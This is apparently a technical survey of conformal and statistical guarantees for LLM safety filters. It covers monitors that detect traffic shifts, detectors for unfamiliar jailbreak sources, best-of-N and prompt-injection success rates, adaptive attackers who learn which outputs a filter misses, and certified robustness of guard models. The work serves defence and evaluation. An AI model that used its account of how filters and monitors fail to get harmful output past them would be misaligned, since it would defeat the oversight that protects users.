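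The operator needs to audit a random sample of outputs. If the operator labeled only blocked outputs, every unsafe output found would count as a catch, which would push the level up. With a random audit, the guarantee applies to the audited outputs. In the example with a step size of 0.01, there can be at most six more audited misses than the target share allows. If the operator audits one output in 100, those six represent roughly 600 misses in the full traffic.

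Kotte tested 16 transfers between datasets, for example from newswire text to social media. The fixed threshold missed its target in 14 of them and released almost nothing in the other two. Even a perfect filter would have had to withhold at least a third of the outputs in every transfer.

Kotte also reports results for an adaptive threshold, but the printed update formula appears to have the wrong sign. The system releases an output if its reliability score is at or above the threshold, so errors should raise the threshold. In the paper they lower it, which releases more outputs. The algorithm and proof in the appendix repeat the formula. The system also withheld fewer outputs on average as the step size grew, as one would expect with the wrong sign. The adaptive results therefore can't be used as evidence about Gibbs and Candès' method.

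Kotte also shows that if a method sees labels only for the outputs it releases, an adversary can break any limit on the error rate among released outputs that must hold at every moment. The adversary only has to make the first released output an error. Kotte concludes that the method also needs labels for withheld outputs, but those would not stop this adversary, because the label for an output always comes after the decision to release it. A guarantee about the long-run average is still possible because it allows for some early errors.

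### Betting that the traffic has changed

Operators who leave the threshold fixed can test repeatedly whether new traffic still resembles the old traffic. Ordinary statistical tests are unsuitable for this because each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. A daily test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days if the results are independent.

A conformal test martingale avoids the problem by treating the test as a betting game. It ranks each new score among the earlier ones and turns the rank into a p-value, breaking ties at random. If the scores are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so betting on them makes no money on average. A gambler who turns one dollar into a large sum therefore has evidence that the scores are not exchangeable.

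One possible bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 − p. The bet is fair because the multiplier averages 1 when p is uniform. If new outputs start to score unusually low and p is 0.1 each time, the money grows by 40% per output and passes 20 dollars after nine outputs.

Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939, limits the chance of a false alarm:

> If the game is fair, the probability that one dollar ever grows to c dollars or more is at most 1/c.

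To see why, suppose gamblers stop on reaching c dollars. The game is fair, so they still hold one dollar on average at any later time. If more than a share 1/c of them had reached c, their money alone would push the average above one dollar. So an alarm set at 20 dollars has at most a 5% chance of ever sounding falsely, however long the monitor runs.

A gambler who always makes the same bet can react slowly to a late change. With the 1.5 − p bet, 1,000 ordinary outputs typically reduce the dollar to almost nothing, and triggering the alarm then takes more than 140 outputs in a row with p = 0.1. Practical versions spread the money over several bets, including not betting, and move it between them.

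Harmless changes break exchangeability too, so the alarm may sound when more users start writing in a language that the guard handles well. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) reduces such alarms with two martingales. One monitors only the inputs, and when it detects a change, the system starts reweighting the calibration data for the new inputs. The other uses labels to test whether the reweighted data explain the new results.

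A simulation with a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, illustrates the idea. A moderate shift towards younger patients led to reweighting but no alarm. A shift to patients much older than those in the training data caused an alarm because reweighting could not account for them. A third change altered the risk at a given age but not the mix of ages, as a new microbe that is especially severe in children might. Only the martingale with labels reacted, which indicated that the relation between inputs and labels had changed. For a filter, the equivalent would be a familiar phrase that has become code for something harmful.

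### Tracking the error rate itself

An operator with labels can test directly whether errors have become more common. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give a method that ignores changes that do little harm. For a filter's miss rate, it works as follows:

1. Before deployment, calculate an upper confidence limit U for the miss rate from labelled unsafe outputs.
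2. Choose a tolerance, such as two percentage points.
3. After each newly labelled unsafe output, calculate a lower confidence limit L for the average miss rate since deployment. This must be a special kind of limit that holds at all times at once.
4. Raise an alarm if L is greater than U plus the tolerance.

If U and L each have at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The new outputs must be independent of each other, but their distribution may keep changing.

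In tests by Podkopaev and Ramdas, the visible size of a change to an image was a poor guide to its effect. They trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and then distorted the images. Shifting and slightly deforming the digits looked the least serious to a human eye, but it was the only distortion that consistently caused a large increase in errors. In another test, they added fog to photographs, and only the thickest fog consistently reduced the coverage of the prediction sets by more than the allowed five points.

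Because L refers to the average since deployment, it can be slow to reflect a sudden failure after a long good record. If a filter misses 1% of its first 10,000 unsafe outputs and 11% after that, the average passes 3% only after another 2,500 unsafe outputs. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any of them does. This reacts faster but weakens the guarantee about false alarms. If each test has a false alarm probability of δ, the average wait until a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps, so an operator who wants 10,000 outputs between false alarms has to set δ to 0.01%.

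Small increases in risk take the longest to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that its method's expected delay depends inversely on the size of the increase. In the betting game, suppose a filter's miss rate should be at most 1% but has risen to 5%. The best bet multiplies the gambler's money by 5 after each miss and by about 0.96 after each catch. Even a gambler who knows the new rate needs about 73 unsafe outputs on average to turn one dollar into 20. If the rate has only doubled to 2%, the gambler needs about 770. If 1% of outputs are unsafe, finding that many in a random sample means labelling about 7,300 or 77,000 outputs, respectively.

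*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also addresses how to limit false alarms while detecting harmful shifts sooner.

### Alarms based on guard scores

Leong's monitor needs no labels. It compares a guard's latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample and raises an alarm if their cumulative distributions differ by too much at any point. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 mostly harmful prompts from a different source. In 86.8% of 800 runs, the monitor raised its first alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without a change. With the 100-score window, the alarm came about 40 prompts after the change on average.

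Real changes are usually less extreme than a switch from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. When Leong mixed the new prompts into ordinary traffic at a constant rate, they had to make up at least 20% of the traffic for the monitor to detect the change 80% of the time. In a simulation, CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, detected the change when the new prompts made up 4% of traffic, but only after about 930 prompts.

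False alarms are the more immediate problem. Leong set the alarm threshold on one fairly uniform set of harmless prompts, then tested it on a mixture of ordinary conversations, code, creative writing and other harmless text. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixture lowered it to 2.6%. The experiment used 3,768 prompts and only one guard, a fine-tuned DeBERTa.

Results on ordinary traffic could well be worse, because Leong removed every prompt that the guard scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing prompts. On mixed traffic, CUSUM's false alarm rate reached about 100% in one run but stayed near 6% in another, and Leong does not claim that CUSUM is robust.

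Leong also tried a test martingale with a fixed reference set of 500 scores. Its false alarm rate was at most 1% for all four guards on test streams drawn from those same scores. Ville's inequality does not necessarily apply, because the p-values all depend on one reference sample. If that sample scores slightly high, every later p-value tends to be slightly too small, and the martingale can eventually grow enough to raise a false alarm even if traffic has not changed. Adding each new score to the reference set, as in the standard method, avoids this problem.

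### Detecting an unfamiliar kind of attack

Qian and colleagues test the narrower question of whether any known source of attacks explains the recent prompts. A source is one attack method used against one language model. A switch from one known method to another should not cause an alarm, because the operator already has data on both.

The Persist-3 detector uses the model's internal representation of each prompt. For every known source, it measures how far the prompt lies from that source's typical representations and converts the distance into a conformal p-value. It then averages −log p over the last ten prompts. This average is usually about 1 for prompts that come from the source, and 2.3 if every p-value is 0.1. Persist-3 takes the lowest average among the known sources and raises an alarm if that lowest average stays at or above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

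Taking the lowest average means that a single source can prevent an alarm if it explains the whole window well. A window that contains two known methods can still cause an alarm, because one source may not explain both. This risk ends 12 prompts after a switch between methods, since each decision depends only on the last 12 prompts.

Qian and colleagues tested 11 attack methods against four language models, treating each method in turn as unknown. Each stream had 1,000 prompts and switched to the unknown method halfway through. Persist-3 detected 45.8% of the unknown sources, and a detector that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8%. Neither raised an alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known source. The margins of error for the two detection rates overlap, but cutting the cumulative detector's memory to ten prompts lowered its rate to 37.7%. Longer memory probably helps,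 although it also carries over evidence from before a switch.

Persist-3 detected attacks more often the farther they lay from the nearest known source, with a correlation of 0.98 across the 11 methods. The detector can therefore miss a new source that resembles a known one, even if that source's attacks get past the filter. The test streams also contained only attack prompts. In ordinary traffic, something would first have to separate the attacks from other prompts, and a new attack that the guard scores as safe might never reach the detector.

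### What to do after an alarm

An alarm does not restore the guarantee, and most alarms do not measure how much of it still holds. One immediate response is to escalate more prompts. Qian and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on a Llama model and escalated every prompt after an alarm. This raised the share of successful attacks that the system stopped by 7.0 to 10.0 percentage points, from 39.7% with one existing guard and 30.4% with another. The system stopped five to eight more successful attacks for every 100 additional prompts escalated. These figures assume that escalation always prevents the harm. Escalating every prompt can only be a temporary measure, because most of the additional escalations in a chatbot's normal traffic would be harmless requests.

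The operator can label a random sample of outputs that arrive after the alarm, including released ones. The outputs that set off the alarm are a poor substitute because they were unusual and may not represent the new traffic. If the sample shows that the miss rate has risen, the operator has to recalibrate on newly labelled outputs. Reweighting the old labels would take less work, but when Leong tried this after an alarm, it failed for three of four guards.

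If the change turns out to be harmless, the monitor needs a new reference sample. Leong recommends a rolling sample for long deployments. A slow, harmful drift can become part of a rolling sample and never cause an alarm, so it seems safer to add only traffic that an audit has cleared. Audits also have to continue when there are no alarms, because new harms can leave the distribution of scores unchanged.

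Each time the operator restarts the monitor, there is another chance of a false alarm. Allowing a 2.5% chance in the first run, 1.25% in the second and half the previous amount in each later run keeps the total chance below 5%. Later runs therefore need more evidence to raise an alarm. In the betting game, the gambler has to reach 40 dollars in the first run and 640 in the fifth.

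## Attackers who adapt to the filter

An attacker can change the traffic on purpose, in whatever way gets harmful outputs past the filter. This leads to what is probably the most serious objection to conformal guarantees for safety filters:

1. A guaranteed miss rate is an average over a fixed distribution of attacks.
2. An attacker chooses what to send after the operator has fixed the filter.
3. The guarantee therefore does not limit the chance that the chosen attack succeeds.

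Suppose a filter misses 1% of unsafe outputs from its calibration distribution. An attacker who learns what the missed outputs have in common, and can get the model to write more like them, may raise the miss rate to nearly 100%. The bound of α + ε for shifted traffic doesn't rule this out, because ε can then be as high as 99%.

The premise about averages is correct. It also applies to category-conditional guarantees and to guarantees with a confidence level.

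Attackers write their prompts after the operator has set the threshold, but so do ordinary users, and this timing alone does not break the guarantee. The guarantee fails when attackers use information about the filter to make unsafe outputs score lower than those in the calibration set. They can get some of this information by submitting prompts and seeing which replies the filter releases, and many guard models are public.

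The conclusion holds for any particular attack, but it does not rule out a guarantee for attackers as a group, because an operator can average over people who adapt instead of over fixed texts.

### Attackers from a fixed pool

*Conf-Guard*, by Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, gives a guarantee for whole conversations. The guarantee holds when attackers adapt within a conversation, provided that the developer picks the attackers at random from a fixed pool.

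The reply is right, but it covers only future attackers from the same pool, with the same skill, time and information. A red team hired for an afternoon does not represent people who spend months on one filter. The guarantee also requires that attackers not improve from one conversation to the next, because the order of the conversations would then matter.

The attackers in the paper's synthetic data had no information about the filter. They saw the target model's unfiltered replies, so they could adapt to the model's refusals but not to the filter's decisions. An operator cannot simply switch the filter on while collecting calibration attacks, because the filter's threshold depends on those attacks.

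The operator can instead freeze the filter and test it on new attackers who have as much information as real ones would. If 59 independently chosen attackers all fail, the operator can be 95% confident that at most 5% of such attackers would succeed. After any change to the threshold, the operator has to repeat the test with new attackers.

Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem also tested whether the guarantee extends to unfamiliar attack strategies. They calibrated on conversations from 10 of their 13 strategies and tested on the other three, using the more compliant version of Gemini as the target. The guarantee held in most cases. One of the failures involved Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier that reads only prompts.

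This was a fairly mild test. The same language model played the attacker in both sets of conversations, and none of its strategies was a response to the filter. The researchers also report results for only one set of three held-out strategies. The result suggests some robustness to new strategies but provides no evidence about attackers who study the filter.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker may need only one success. If the miss rate is 1%, the probability that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is

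1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

To keep this probability below 5%, the operator needs a miss rate of about 0.05% per attempt, which raises the minimum number of calibration examples from 99 to 1,999.

Attempts are seldom independent, because some requests are much harder to get past the safeguards than others. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each harmful request its own fixed probability of success. They assume that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution with parameters a and b. The share of requests that succeed at least once in N attempts is then

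1 − Γ(a + b)Γ(b + N) / (Γ(b)Γ(a + b + N)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The table compares three cases in which the average success rate on a single attempt is 1%. The middle column uses a = 0.1 and b = 9.9.

| Attempts per request | Every request has a 1% chance each time | Chances vary by the Beta distribution | One request in 100 always succeeds, the rest never |
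|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 1% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 37% | 1% |

The same miss rate for single attempts can therefore go with very different risks from a persistent attacker. Even a ranking of attacks by first-attempt success can be wrong for repeated attempts. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, an attack method that was less successful than another on the first attempt had overtaken it by the 15th. Using only 100 attempts per request, their model predicted success rates after 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with about 12 points for a simpler method.

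Real results also fall between the extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the security firm Gray Swan's tests of an older Anthropic model. Prompt injections, which hide instructions in text that the model reads, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100.

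Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. Someone who learns from each failure may do better on later attempts than on the first, and the success rate can then exceed the rate for independent attempts.

An operator can avoid assumptions about how one attacker's attempts depend on each other by treating them all as a single calibration example. Suppose 99 attackers make 100 attempts each, and the operator records the lowest score among each attacker's unsafe outputs. With a 1% target, the usual rule sets the threshold at the lowest of these 99 scores. The probability that a new attacker from the same pool gets any unsafe output through in 100 attempts is then at most 1%, as long as the filter's reactions do not change what attackers try. The threshold becomes much stricter, because only each attacker's lowest score counts.

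Even this guarantee does not cover attackers who copy each other. Once somebody publishes a working attack, others can use it without any skill, so later attackers no longer resemble those in the calibration pool.

Updating the threshold after each label keeps the long-run miss rate near its target for any sequence of outputs, even one that an attacker chooses. Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) offer another method with a long-run guarantee on adversarial data in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*. An attacker can still get some unsafe outputs past the filter, because a long-run average doesn't rule out individual misses.

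### Allowing for small changes to an input

Another approach assumes that attackers may know everything about the filter but limits how much they can change an input. *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for images. In the paper's tests on a collection of small photographs, ordinary conformal prediction sets with a 90% target contained the right label only about 30% of the time after an attacker made changes too small for people to notice.

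An operator can protect a filter against attackers who adapt to it by adding a safety margin to the threshold. Suppose no change the attacker is allowed to make can lower the guard's score by more than M. The operator calculates the usual threshold t, then blocks every output that scores t − M or higher. An unsafe output that scored at least t before the change still scores at least t − M afterwards, so the miss rate is at most α whichever allowed change the attacker picks.

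Gendler and colleagues find M with randomised smoothing. They add random noise to many copies of an image, average the scores and apply the inverse normal distribution function to the average. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker can move the image by at most δ, the smoothed score changes by at most δ/σ.

That proof assumes an exact average, but a finite number of copies gives only an estimate. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) repairs the guarantee by allowing for sampling error. According to *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), the basic repair often produces sets that contain every label, which is why the first paper adds two techniques to shrink them.

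Jeary and colleagues avoid sampling by using software that bounds a neural network's output over all allowed changes to its input. To apply one version of their method to a filter, the operator finds the lowest score that each unsafe calibration output could have after an allowed change and uses the conformal rule on these worst-case scores. A new unsafe output's worst-case score is exchangeable with them, and the attacker cannot push its actual score any lower, so the rank argument still limits the miss rate to α.

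All these methods require the inputs to be exchangeable before the attacker changes them. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, state that the attacker must not control the distribution of unchanged inputs. The guarantee doesn't cover someone who writes an entirely new request instead of slightly altering an existing one.

Limits on the size of a change also suit images better than text. A photograph with slightly different pixels still shows the same thing. For text, methods such as *AdaptDel* (2025) measure a change by the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. But a paraphrase can keep the meaning while changing nearly every word, and adding "not" can reverse it with a single edit.

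Zargarbashi and colleagues tested a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. The table shows the share of articles for which each method certified that insertions would not change the predicted topic. The method that uses less computation needs only one model run for the certificate itself, but it may wrongly approve up to 5% of inputs on average.

| Tokens an attacker may insert | Full certificate | Cheaper method |
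|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| 1 | 89.3% | 70.7% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 23.9% |
| 5 | 14.6% | 4.5% |

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) uses a similar idea to classify prompts as "safe" or "harmful". The model judges many copies of a prompt, each keeping only a random selection of its tokens, and the majority decides. If a prompt has 100 tokens and each copy keeps ten, replacing one token affects 10% of the copies, so it cannot overturn a majority of more than 60%. Replacing seven tokens affects over half the copies and could overturn any majority. The certification condition printed in the paper is looser than this calculation and would certify some decisions that an attacker could reverse.

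Output filters have a further problem because attackers control the prompt, not the output, and changing one word of a prompt can completely change the answer. A limit on edits to the prompt therefore does not limit how much the output changes.

*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) uses a representation that the attack cannot change, so the score stays the same and the ordinary guarantee holds exactly without a margin. The paper is about detecting network intrusions. A text filter could similarly ignore changes in capitalization by converting everything to lower case, but it is hard to think of a representation that captures harmful meaning and stays the same under every rewording.

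### Verifying the guard itself

Formal verification aims to prove that a guard flags every input in a region. A proof that covered all harmful text would fully answer the objection about adaptive attackers, but researchers are far from having one. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) checked three guards they had trained from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They examined only the last step, which turns the guard's internal representation of a text into a score.

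The representation is a list of numbers x₁, …, x_d, and the score rises with the weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d. The researchers drew a box around the representations of 10,000 toxic texts, after rotating the axes to make it fit more tightly. The lowest score in the box is at the corner where each number is smallest if its weight is positive and largest if its weight is negative. If that corner scores above the threshold, the guard flags every point in the box.

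All three guards failed, both with a single box and with several smaller ones. This is weaker evidence of danger than it may seem, because many points in such a box may correspond to no text at all, and the researchers cannot turn the failing points back into text. They also found that some of the original toxic texts scored as low as 0.002, far below the thresholds. A box around all the examples has to fail if the guard misses even one, and an ordinary test would have found those misses.

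Kezins and colleagues also fitted Gaussian distributions to the representations to estimate how much of the modelled harm each guard flags. The estimates were 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its estimate to 100%, but the guard then flagged 59 of 100 harmless test texts instead of six.

These estimates depend on the shape of the distribution, unlike conformal guarantees. The Llama guard's threshold was the lowest score among 100 toxic test texts, which is also the conformal threshold for a 1% target. A threshold set this way misses about 1% of similar texts on average, by the rank argument, but the Gaussian estimate for this guard is 20%. The Gaussian model for this guard leaves out correlations between the numbers in the representation, which may explain part of the difference.

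Even if a guard had passed, the proof would have covered only toxicity. An attacker could still look for a harmful text whose representation lies outside the box.
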